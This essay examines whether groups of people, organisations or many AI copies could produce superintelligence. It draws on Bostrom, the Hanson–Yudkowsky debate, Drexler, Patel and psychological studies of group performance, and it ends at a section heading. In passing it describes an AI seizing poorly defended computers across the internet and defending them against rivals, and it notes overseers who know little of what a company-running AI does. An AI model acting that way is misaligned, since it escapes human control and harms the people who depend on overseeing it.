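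Animals provide some evidence that numbers and organisation can't replace every ability. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and the brains of elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than human ones. Yet none of these animals uses complex language or makes elaborate long-term plans, while people in small, isolated hunter-gatherer bands do both. Specific features of the human brain must explain much of the difference. Bostrom also mentions people who can't hum or recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal, which suggests that some talents need their own circuitry. There may be other talents for which no human brain has the circuitry, and organising people better would not supply it.

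The comparison with animals shows that such gaps can exist, but not that many important problems lie beyond people who can explain their ideas, write them down and leave them for the next generation to correct. Bostrom thought that some problems would probably defeat any number of unaided humans, but said that we can't clearly see which ones. His suggestions included certain scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of art and strategy. He also speculated that philosophers make slow progress because the human brain is bad at philosophy, though the slow progress could have other causes.

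Bostrom rated collectives more highly if they were large enough. He imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every 10 billion is born with Einstein's ability, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such scientists alive at once, and Bostrom considered it a collective superintelligence. PhilGoetz, the *Superintelligence 5* participant who had counted scientific advances, thought most of that talent would go to waste. He wrote that there may be a thousand times as many composers now as in Mozart's day, with better training, but there are not a thousand Mozarts. Researchers can read only so many papers, and most of their attention goes to a few authors. Another participant objected that the examples were biased, because people remember particular times and places because of their geniuses.

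Bostrom also allowed that MegaEarth's inhabitants might improve their communication and working methods until they became something like one mind, with abilities none of them had separately. A group could then reach a problem that was previously beyond it by first making itself more intelligent. In principle, then, his argument leaves Engelbart's route open. In practice he thought it would be slow. He wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

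rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

People already put a huge amount of optimisation power, or skilled effort at improvement, into making organisations more efficient. Bostrom guessed that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2% a year, it would take 35 years to double. Some of the effort only keeps organisations from getting worse as the world around them changes. Even if their recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement, suddenly fell sharply, people would still have to do the work at human speed, so he expected any takeoff by this route to last decades or centuries.

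### Replies on behalf of organisations

When a commenter cited Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of advantages against Benthall's post, Benthall replied that most of them also apply to organisations, because organisations have computers too. A company can copy its software, edit it and run it on faster machines. Benthall added that brains have some useful properties, and that the best design for a thinking system might use both brains and computers.

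One critic answered that if organisations could easily become much more powerful, the ambitious ones would already have done so. Becoming entirely digital might change that, the critic said, but an organisation's slowest parts are its members, and someone would have to copy them into software to get the full benefit. The critic was right that the members are a limit, but an organisation doesn't need every advantage of being digital to improve a great deal.

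The argument from past failure is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that how far something has improved so far doesn't show where it will stop. Someone living just before the invention of writing could have argued that if human groups were capable of a great leap in intelligence, they would already have made it. Bostrom suggested that spoken language, and perhaps writing and printing, had each increased humanity's collective ability so much that one more innovation of that size would produce a collective superintelligence. He gave no reason to expect another one soon. Spoken language depended on features of the brain that other animals lack, so it is partly an example of a better mind. Writing and printing are better examples for Engelbart's side because they improved how people communicate without requiring a better brain.

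A very large AI might also have organisational problems. Light takes a hundredth of a second to cross Bostrom's planet-sized system and return, which would feel like nearly three hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Bostrom expected such minds to move into the same building if they needed to talk often. An AI spread over a wider area would have to let its parts work independently for long stretches and then reconcile their results, as a company with distant branch offices does. Identical goals would prevent some conflicts, but two copies of the AI that had seen different evidence could still disagree about what to do, or duplicate each other's work. Sharing memories would help only if the copies stored them in compatible forms.

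### When the tools can think

Yudkowsky's figure of 2% assumes that the computer handles the text while the person does the thinking. If the computer can suggest the argument or find flaws in it, it does some of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to the person. Yudkowsky made this exception himself in 2008, writing that it would be "a different story" if UberTool's product were itself a mind, able to take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing.

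AI companies have begun to build tools of this kind. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, reported that these companies were increasingly using AI systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data, although the systems of the time struggled with longer and vaguer tasks. It argued that if later systems could do all of AI research, from choosing the questions to testing the results, the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This prediction depends on complete automation, but the assumption behind the 2% already fails for a company that uses AI for half of its research, and such a company is still an organisation of people and computers.

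The argument about suppliers still holds in a weaker form. A laboratory whose AI writes excellent software still has to buy chips and electricity, and better software doesn't make factories quicker to build. How much the laboratory gains from becoming more productive depends on the share of progress that it makes itself. If that share were 60% instead of Yudkowsky's 1%, becoming 50% more productive would raise its overall rate of progress by 30%.

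People still can't rewrite their own brains, but this matters less as machines do more of the thinking. Bostrom's argument about quality has a similar limit. He thought that groups of unenhanced people couldn't solve some problems, but a team might solve them if it included a machine with talents no person has.

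## The case that progress comes from many interacting systems

Hanson thought that every team and every mind depends on tools, parts and ideas from outside, and that none would get far ahead of the rest by working alone. He thought this would still be true of a team with a general AI. He and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects would have almost no precedent, but they disagreed about whether one hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%.

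### Why UberTool stayed imaginary

Hanson based UberTool on the fact that people use some tools to improve others. Sometimes these improvements form a loop, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips run better software. When the loop is short and each tool greatly helps the next, all the tools in it improve together in what Hanson called a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon end, and he thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool planned to start another and keep it inside one company until the company's costs were low enough to dominate most industries.

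Engelbart had nearly everything this plan called for, including a skilled team and about ten years of support before funding ran short. Yet the team didn't displace anyone, and its tools didn't seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving tools.

Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed a crucial idea. He doubted that travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up in a large community of people who make and use them. Someone who has seen a modern word processor knows what to aim for, but still has to work out what should happen when two people edit the same line or the power fails during a save.

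Hanson then asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to outpace the rest of the world if Engelbart's team couldn't. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could redesign the mind that does the designing, while Engelbart's tools left the human brain unchanged. Hanson had argued a few months earlier that being able to modify your own mind doesn't give you the wisdom to modify it well. EURISKO supports his point, but an AI that was also an excellent AI researcher would have both the ability and the wisdom.

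### What lets a leader pull away

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others, using makers of lawnmowers and mobile phones as examples. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when winning once makes winning again easier. It is narrower when competitors can copy each other, share technical standards, or buy parts from each other, because a supplier gains from its customer's success.

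Hanson thought these conditions had changed over time. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. Farming and industry also spread at the expense of older ways of living, but the gains were much less concentrated. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily between groups.

Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it. An AI might take over poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. AI projects with different values might also have good reasons to hide their discoveries, whereas Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists. By this stage the two men largely agreed about what would let one project pull ahead, but disagreed about how strongly those conditions would apply to AI.

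### Growth modes

Hanson described a growth mode as a long period in which humanity's population and use of resources grow in a characteristic way. He identified three great transitions, the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and judged that they had raised the growth rate by similar amounts. He expected the next transition to look roughly like the others, whatever caused it. If so, the world economy could grow enormously faster without any one project taking over.

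He attributed the rise of farming and industry to scale. People could settle in one place once they had accumulated enough small skills with plants and animals to live off the land nearby. Industry needed networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough to support them. Scientific ways of thinking had appeared many times before and hadn't been very useful on their own. If he was right, a brilliant individual in 1500 could not have started the industrial revolution through intelligence alone.

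Yudkowsky thought Hanson's graph was a poor guide to how a self-improving mind would grow, because nearly everything on it was the work of human brains that had stayed more or less the same. He thought it would be strange to expect the same growth from a self-rewriting AI as from a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. Hanson answered that he meant his estimate to average over whatever the next big innovation turned out to be.

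Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's view against history. If changes to the thinking or optimising process itself matter most, the arrival of human culture should stand out far above farming and industry, but he saw no sign that it did. He looked too at five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals about 600 million years ago. Perhaps two were changes of the kind Yudkowsky emphasised, though Hanson admitted that the record is poor.

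Three transitions are very few to base a forecast on, and Hanson himself estimated a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky could well be right about AI even if Hanson was right about farming.

### A theory of cities

Hanson illustrated the argument about small insights in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post. In 2002 the land in and around New York, equal in area to a square 52 miles across, was worth about $5.5 trillion without its buildings. On Hanson's figures, this was more than a quarter of the value of all land in the developed world. People pay so much mainly because they want to be near the other people there. If somebody knew how to make people expect the same kind of company elsewhere, they could make trillions on any of thousands of other squares.

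Hanson then imagined some very clever people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities. They use it to design a much better city, and everyone pays to move in. They spend the profits on improving the theory, and eventually build a war machine and enslave the rest of us. Nobody worries about this, because a city works well when many details are right, and no one understands all of them. Hanson thought minds were also vast structures of interdependent parts, and would also improve best by gradual steps.

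The analogy is a good reason to doubt that a single insight would produce a superintelligence, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. Programmers can copy a piece of software, change the copy, test it and delete it if it isn't better, which a mayor can't do with New York. They could therefore get thousands of details right much faster than city planners can, provided they had a reliable way to tell which changes were improvements.

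Hanson's belief in accumulated detail also led him to defend Cyc, Lenat's project after EURISKO. Lenat had concluded that AIs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge, so his team set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the program had enough to read and ask questions. Hanson found this plausible and thought researchers overrated clever designs. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only words linked to other words.

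Large language models have since given some support to both views. They depend on a huge amount of other people's writing, much as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge would suggest. But they learn from it by a general method, without anyone entering it fact by fact. A single company can therefore take in what millions of people have worked out without hiring them or trading with them, which makes it less dependent on the wider community than Engelbart was.

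### Services without a central mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepted that AI could improve AI very quickly but saw no need for a single mind to do it. He argued that advances in AI will make it possible to automate or speed up all human tasks, a few at a time. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, so he concluded that advances in AI will speed up all of AI research, including the work that produces the next advance.

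AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs. One system might look for better training methods, another write tests, and a third lay out chips. Better chips let the first system try more methods, and better methods improve the system that lays out chips. None of these systems has to cover every subject or rewrite itself. The multiplication factor, k, could be above 1 for the collection even though no single system had a k of its own.

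Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. If a customer wants help designing aircraft and no system can provide it, other services build one that can. In a talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The collection can handle almost any task because it can develop whatever it lacks. It may well produce AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps and use tools, but Drexler regarded them as products, not as the source of progress.

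Drexler also thought that keeping development separate from use was better engineering. A company with a fleet of self-driving cars can use experience from millions of miles of driving a day to improve the software, then test the new version and send it to every car. A car that rewrote its own software would learn only from its own journeys, and nobody could test the result before it was on the road. Drexler also did not think that putting all AI research inside one agent would make the research any simpler.

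Drexler therefore disagreed with Yudkowsky much more about the structure of a self-improving system than about its speed. He called the automation of AI research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion and saw no obvious limit to how fast it could go. He also gave no reason to expect, as Hanson did, that the gains would spread across the economy, since one company could own all the services.

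Drexler thought that developers would, or easily could, build translation, theorem proving and aircraft design as largely separate systems. Companies now sell single models that translate, write programs and prove theorems, so generality has come from individual models more than he expected. He was closer to right in expecting development to be separate from use, because companies usually train a model, test it and release a fixed version to everyone. He also saw no compelling value in general-purpose agents, which is hard to reconcile with business owners wanting an AI that can act as an agent, running a shop and making money with as little supervision as possible.

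### A firm that can copy its staff

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, assumed that AIs can already do basically anything a person can do and asked what a company made up entirely of them would be like. He gave himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He thought people were paying too much attention to how clever each AI would be and too little to what AIs could do together because they are software.

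The most important of these advantages is copying. If Google had one AI as good as its best engineer, it could make a million copies. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign them to a thousand projects at once. It could even replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, who cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees today.

Like Bostrom, Patel expected the copies to pool what they learned. A central AI would send out specialised versions of itself and take back their knowledge, so that decisions about new products would draw on every customer's complaints. Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one AI executive if its decisions were valuable enough. Patel wrote that such a firm would look from outside like "a unified intelligence".

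He borrowed a question from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who had asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answered that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. A firm may even fail to reproduce itself over time, since its founders leave and its culture changes. An automated firm would not have this problem. It could run two copies of a department under different structures, compare the results, and copy the better department wherever it was needed.

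Malone's design tool has to predict how a new organisational structure will work, but Patel's firm could try structures out, which would remove one of the main obstacles to the organisational route. If the firm used the best structures to search for better ones, organisational design might become recursive in practice as well as in principle.

Patel may have exaggerated how well the copies would work together. He expected almost no miscommunication, because AIs could exchange their internal representations directly. But he added in a note that it might be better for them to communicate in discrete symbols, because compressing a thought can turn it into a useful insight. A million copies of one engineer would also tend to miss the same things. Patel cited evidence that larger populations produce more new ideas, but that evidence comes from people who differ from one another. If the thousands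 of small insights Hanson described come from people with different jobs and complaints, a million copies of one talented person would supply fewer of them than would be expected from a million workers. Specialising the copies would help, though it's uncertain how much.

### Many winners or a few giants

Hanson expected the gains from AI to spread through trade and copying, while Patel described firms that might become much larger than any today. Patel relied on the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that companies exist because making a new deal on the open market for every task would cost too much. As coordination inside a company gets cheaper, the company can grow. If a firm can create an expert for any job by running another copy of an AI, it has less reason to pay another firm for the work.

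Patel suggested that better AI might shift the balance further towards large firms, but he expected markets to go on selecting among them and did not predict that one firm would take over the whole economy. A company needs an outside test of whether its internal plans are working, and profits and losses provide it. A firm that had grown too large could keep improving by its own measures while losing touch with what customers wanted.

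By Hanson's own conditions, Patel's firm should pull further ahead than Engelbart's laboratory could, because it would buy less from other firms and its employees wouldn't take its ideas to a competitor. Patel pointed out that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but can't get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving behind it, without stealing them. The firm would still need chips and customers, though. And if several companies had models of similar quality, each could make a million copies, so copying would give none of them much of a lead. So the disagreement between Hanson and Patel depends a great deal on how long one company can keep a much better model to itself.

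### An explosion of societies

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argued that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, and that the picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. The Sumerian system worked even though a scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy.

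As with Bostrom's similar examples, writing is better evidence than language that progress comes from many interacting systems, because language also needed a better brain. Evans and his colleagues noted that primate intelligence increased with social group size, but if larger groups favoured cleverer animals, individual brains also improved.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also found evidence inside AI models. With other researchers, they studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that work through a problem in writing before answering it. This writing often resembled a discussion among people with different points of view who question and correct each other. When the researchers encouraged the models to reason this way, accuracy on hard problems improved. Models also came to reason this way more often when they were rewarded only for correct answers during training.

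Evans and colleagues took this to mean that good reasoning is social even within a single mind. But the finding could equally support the case for a single general AI, because a model that can argue usefully with itself gets some of the benefits of a group without having to coordinate other members. The finding makes it harder to say where one mind ends and a group begins, but it doesn't show that a group of models would do better than one.

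They also wanted designers to deliberately use what social scientists know about teams. They wrote that a model currently reasons in a single conversation, whereas effective groups have specialists, hierarchies and organised disagreement. An AI facing a hard problem might split into several copies, give each a different part, and let any copy that got stuck set up a smaller group of its own. For larger systems they proposed institutions that can work whoever fills their fixed roles, as a courtroom can with its judge, lawyers and jury. Both people and AIs would hold these roles, some of which would exist to check the others.

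The four accounts give people different roles. Evans and his colleagues imagined eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. In Patel's firm, people remain only as shareholders and customers, and he worried that the shareholders would know almost nothing about what the AI running their company was doing. Drexler wanted people to guide how developers apply AI, but he thought basic research could proceed quickly with little human guidance. Hanson's argument about accumulated insights doesn't require the contributors to be human.

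Evans and his colleagues expected intelligence to grow like a city. Hanson had already used the same comparison to explain why minds would not explode, and the newer paper gives no estimate of speed to compare with his. It describes the intelligence explosion as "already here" in the way people and AIs work together. In 2008 Yudkowsky complained about people who said that humanity was already in an intelligence explosion. He wanted to keep separate words for inventing agriculture and for a mind rewriting its own code, if only so that people could argue about whether the two would turn out alike. The same complaint applies here, because showing that intelligence is social does not show that the multiplication factor for societies is above 1.

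### Is a company of AIs an organisation?

Each member of Patel's firm is already a general AI, and someone has to build the first one before anybody can copy it. So although the firm's power comes from how its members work together, it does not support Vaniver's claim that organisational design would produce such an AI. It is more relevant to atucker's question of how clever a group can become.

Drexler's services would be better evidence for the organisational route. If each service is narrow and the collection can still do almost anything, the generality comes from how the services are combined. This case weakens as single models become able to do more by themselves.

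Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies of a model, and they solve 20 out of 100 hard problems. When the firm changes only how the copies work together, they solve 30. When it instead keeps the original arrangement and uses a better model, they solve 60. In this firm the better model matters more, although the better arrangement still helps. If the two results were reversed, organisation would matter more. The comparison is fair only if both versions use the same amount of computing, because otherwise the gain might come from extra computing. Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on AI teams.

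The test is harder to apply if the copies share all their memories and exchange thoughts directly, as Patel imagined. Changing how they communicate would then be much like redesigning a single mind. An engineer who found a better way to connect them could accurately call the change either a reorganisation or a rewrite.

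## How far groups of people outperform their best member

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s, so there is far more evidence about ordinary human groups than about automated firms or planets full of Einsteins. Their experiments can show whether people working together ever solve a problem that the best of them couldn't solve alone. Engelbart's plan depends on this happening repeatedly. Most of the groups met only once, for a few hours, so the experiments can't show how an organisation would perform after many reorganisations.

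### Why the kind of task matters

Suppose one person can pull a weight of 100 kilograms and four people together can pull 105. The group has outdone any single member, but something has clearly gone wrong. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, use this invented example to explain why psychologists first estimate a group's potential. This is what the members would achieve if they worked separately and someone then combined their results in the best possible way. Process loss is the part of this potential that the group loses to poor coordination, communication or motivation. The four people might pull at slightly different moments, or each might slack off because nobody can tell who is pulling hard. Groups sometimes have process gains too, for example when members try harder because others are relying on them, so

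actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains

The best way to combine results depends on the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner published a classification that researchers still use.

- In an additive task, the group's result is the sum of what its members do, as when people pull on a rope or list ideas. The group's potential is higher than its best member's and rises with every person who joins.
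- In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, such as guesses at the weight of an ox. High guesses cancel low ones, so the average should beat most of the members, according to the University of Oregon's *Task performance*, an outline of Steiner's types.
- In a disjunctive task, the group has to settle on one answer, as with a mathematics problem. Its potential equals the performance of its best member.
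- In a conjunctive task, everyone has to succeed. Climbers roped together move at the speed of the slowest, so adding people tends to make the group worse.

Real projects mix these types. Building an airliner is conjunctive, because every part has to work, but it is also divisible, so a manager can give each part to someone who is good at it. Solving a single hard problem is usually disjunctive. Good management alone can't make a group beat its best member at such a task, because the group's potential is only what that member could do alone. To do better, the members have to change each other's thinking and reach an answer that none of them had at the start.

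Many groups don't even reach their potential. In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that people would have far more ideas, and better ones, if they brainstormed together. Experimenters tested this by comparing groups with the same number of people working in separate rooms, whose lists they combined after crossing out duplicates. The groups hardly ever produced as many ideas as the people in separate rooms, and on average their ideas were no better. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that the main reason is that only one person in a group can speak at a time while everyone else has to wait.

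When group members have to wait their turn to speak, a manager can fix this for free by asking them to write their ideas down before they talk. The same people then produce more, which is the kind of gain that supporters of better organisation have in mind. But the change brings no further gain once nobody has to wait. No redesign that only removes process losses can raise a group's output above what its members could have produced separately.

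### Voting and shared mistakes

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Each is right 60% of the time, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. On average about 61 of them will be right, and bad luck will rarely move enough votes to put the right answer in the minority. If C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 101, the chance that the majority is right is

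sum of C(101, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(101 − j), for j from 51 to 101 ≈ 98%

If each person independently has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority of a group of 101 will be right about 98% of the time. With only 11 people, it would be right about 75% of the time. The larger group does much better than any of its members, although nobody has learned anything from anyone else. But a group whose members are usually wrong does worse than they do individually. If each person is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

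These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out, in real groups they often aren't, because people read the same newspapers, went to similar universities and listen to each other. Suppose a quarter of the questions are misleading. On these, each person has only a 30% chance of being right, and on the rest the chance is 70%:

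(0.75 × 70%) + (0.25 × 30%) = 60%

Each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority is now almost certain to be right about ordinary questions and wrong about misleading ones, so it is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Hiring another thousand people with the same background won't help, though hiring a few who find different questions misleading might.

Voting also works best when members are about equally good. If one of the 101 people were right 99% of the time, the group would do better to ask her than to vote, provided it knew who she was. And a vote can only choose among answers that somebody has already thought of, and choosing is seldom the hard part of a scientific problem.

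### Finding an answer and recognising it

Large groups have a better chance of thinking of the answer in the first place. If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 500 people it is over 99%. If each person's chance is zero, however, it remains zero for any number of people.

AISafety.info doubted that ten thousand average physicists would have invented general relativity. If each had one chance in ten thousand and they worked independently, there would again be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But nobody knows whether an average physicist's chance was one in ten thousand, one in a billion or zero. Bostrom's MegaEarth avoids this difficulty because its population includes many people as able as Einstein.

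A group in which someone has the right answer still has to recognise it. Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, tested this with two kinds of puzzle, which they gave to 296 people online. In one, people had to draw a closed loop through a network, visiting every point exactly once. In the other, a game called Geography, two players take turns moving along a network without revisiting a point, and whoever reaches a dead end loses. People had to find the next move that guaranteed a win. Roughly 18% of people solved the hard versions of each puzzle.

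The puzzles differ in how easy their answers are to check. Anyone can check a loop by tracing it with a finger. To check a winning move in Geography, a person has to consider every reply the opponent could make, every answer to each reply, and so on. After trying a puzzle alone, participants judged a correct solution, a wrong one and their own. Among those who had failed the hard puzzles, 88% accepted a correct loop but only 36% accepted a correct Geography move.

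If we assume that everyone who solved a puzzle also recognises the right answer to it, the share of people who would vote for that answer is

loop: 18% + (88% × 82%) ≈ 90%

Geography: 18% + (36% × 82%) ≈ 48%

A large group will therefore almost always adopt the correct loop but tend to vote down the correct move. Amir and colleagues ran simulations based on their measurements, and groups playing Geography did best with 12 members. Larger groups were more likely to contain someone who had found the answer, but less likely to accept it.

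The participants never talked to each other, and in a real meeting someone who had found the winning move could have explained it. But explanation doesn't always work. In a 1954 study that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, three-man US Air Force crews discussed a problem. About one crew in ten failed to adopt the right answer when the pilot had already found it, compared with a third of crews when the gunner, the lowest-ranking member, had found it.

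Amir and colleagues suggested having a large group propose solutions and a separate group of experts choose among them. This is sensible, but it needs experts who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Mathematicians can check a proof and programmers can run a program, so large organisations ought to do better in those fields than in strategy or philosophy, where the right answer may look no better than several wrong ones.

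### Trials against the best member

Groups can easily appear to beat individuals when they haven't gained anything from working together. In *Neural Correlates of Group Versus Individual Problem Solving Revealed by fMRI*, 24 people answered 73.7% of problems correctly as members of three-person teams and 56.3% alone. The researchers themselves warned that this was not evidence of teamwork. A person working alone failed 43.7% of the time, so if the failures were independent, the chance that at least one of three separate people succeeded would be

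1 − 0.437³ ≈ 92%

Real failures are never fully independent, because some problems are hard for everybody, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, the teams may have done worse than three people working separately.

*When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014) used a stricter comparison in one of its experiments, scoring each group against its own best member. In that experiment, 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival in space, first alone and then in groups of about four. Groups that learned, through an analogy, to identify their best member and build on that person's answer finished about 3 points ahead of that member on average, while groups in the two comparison conditions finished about 1.4 and 2.5 points behind. This simple change of procedure turned an average loss into an average gain, but scores varied so much within each condition that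 many groups that followed it must still have fallen short of their best member.

Some of the best evidence that groups can outperform their best member comes from the psychologist Patrick Laughlin's experiments with code-breaking puzzles. Ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, and players work out which is which by proposing sums in letters and seeing the answers, also in letters. Laughlin found that groups of three or more needed fewer attempts than the best of the same number of individuals. Each sum has many consequences, so one member can notice what another has missed, and everybody can see that an inference is correct once someone points it out. The groups reasoned better than their best members would have alone, although a patient individual could have solved the same puzzles with more attempts.

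Groups might have more to contribute on harder tasks. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign imaginary students to rooms. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and there were rules, such as that two particular students couldn't share. The experimenters made the task harder by adding students, rooms and rules. Participants worked first alone and later in teams that communicated by typed messages. Teams were more efficient than their most efficient member on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones.

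The gain came from speed. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...* found that on the hardest versions, teams were as fast as their fastest members, which more than made up for their somewhat worse solutions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites the experiment for the claim that teams almost always beat their best performer on complex tasks. This makes the result sound much more impressive than it was, because the teams increased their output by assigning rooms quickly, not by solving a harder problem.

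It is also unclear whether the pattern holds up. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave similar room-assignment problems to 85 people, who could talk to each other as well as type. Working together improved scores on the simple versions and lowered them on the complex ones, the reverse of what the researchers expected from earlier studies. They had wanted 152 participants, and those they recruited made only seven three-person groups for each level of difficulty. The study is too small to overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that how people communicate can change whether working as a team helps.

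### A general factor in group performance

Nornagest objected that the best organisation differs from problem to problem. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) offered some reason to think that groups have a more general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists describe this tendency with a statistical factor called general intelligence. Woolley and her colleagues looked for a similar factor in groups.

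Their first study gave 40 groups of three people up to five hours of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores, and the next largest for 18%. The groups then played draughts against a computer, and those with higher factor scores did better (a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A second study of 152 groups found a similar factor that accounted for 44% of the variation.

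Members' individual intelligence seemed to matter little. Across both studies, the factor had a correlation of 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking. Woolley and colleagues thought it would be much easier to raise a group's intelligence than a person's, and asked whether better electronic tools might help. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, 2021) later pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way members worked together was the best predictor of that factor, ahead of their individual skill.

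*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed the studies published up to 2019 and found that every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. The factor's average correlation with performance on later tasks was 0.26, so it explained about 7% of the differences between groups on those tasks. Most of the studies were too small to detect the relationships they tested for.

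The large 2021 analysis doesn't settle the matter, because it used only studies based on its own team's tests, as Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) point out in *High-performing teams*. When they tested 29 groups of students, two factors fitted the results better than one. They also cite work by Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta in which members' average intelligence explained around 80% of the differences between groups. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) add in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* that the eye-photograph test partly measures vocabulary, so a group may score well on it simply because its members know more words.

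Woolley's position has become more complicated. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, reanalysed the same 22 studies and concluded that a group's ability has three parts: collective memory, attention and reasoning. The new model worked especially well for groups whose members had already spent time together. That would be encouraging for organisations, which last longer than most laboratory groups.

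Even if the factor is real, it compares groups only with other groups. Suppose one group solves six problems out of ten on every test and another solves four. The first is more intelligent by Woolley's definition, even if its cleverest member would have solved eight alone. The factor supports the idea that good collaboration is a general skill, which Engelbart's proposal requires. His proposal also requires that a group can outdo its best member, which the factor doesn't measure.

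### Kasparov against the World

Longer projects give groups a better chance of outperforming their best member. In the game that Robert Miles called "kind of weird", Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played against a World team of more than 50,000 people. Microsoft hosted the game over four months in 1999. The team had about a day to vote on each move and played the one with the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves.

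A plain vote among amateurs would probably have lost quickly, because most voters can't tell a deep move from a plausible one. The World did better because it was better organised. Four young players published recommendations, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, gathered analysis from an online forum used by strong players and people with chess programs. The voters followed her advice for most of the game. Kasparov said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

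The World troubled Kasparov for longer than Krush would have been expected to by herself. But she wasn't the strongest player who contributed, the World had computers, and Kasparov could read much of its discussion. The World also still lost. Working together closed much of the gap between its members and Kasparov, then the best player alive, but didn't bring them up to his level.

### A proof on a blog

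In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to work with him in the comments on his blog to find a new proof of a theorem about a generalised form of noughts and crosses. If the board has enough dimensions, any set containing a fixed share of its cells, even 1%, must include a complete line. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers hoped for a more elementary proof.

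In the first Polymath project, 27 people wrote about 800 comments over 37 days, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded. The project solved a problem that was hard for professional mathematicians. It is less clear whether the group outperformed its best member, because its most active contributors included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Either might have found the proof alone, given more time. Collaboration definitely sped up the work, and it also brought together people who knew different branches of mathematics.

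A later Polymath project gives a better idea of which part of the work a group does well. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group improved his argument and reduced the figure to 4,680. James Maynard and Tao then independently found a different method. Maynard used it to reach 600, and a second stage of the project reduced that to 246. Individuals found the methods, and the group was extremely good at improving them. This is a single line of research, but it is close to atucker's prediction that a super-university would help incremental work much more than breakthroughs.

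### Forecasting teams

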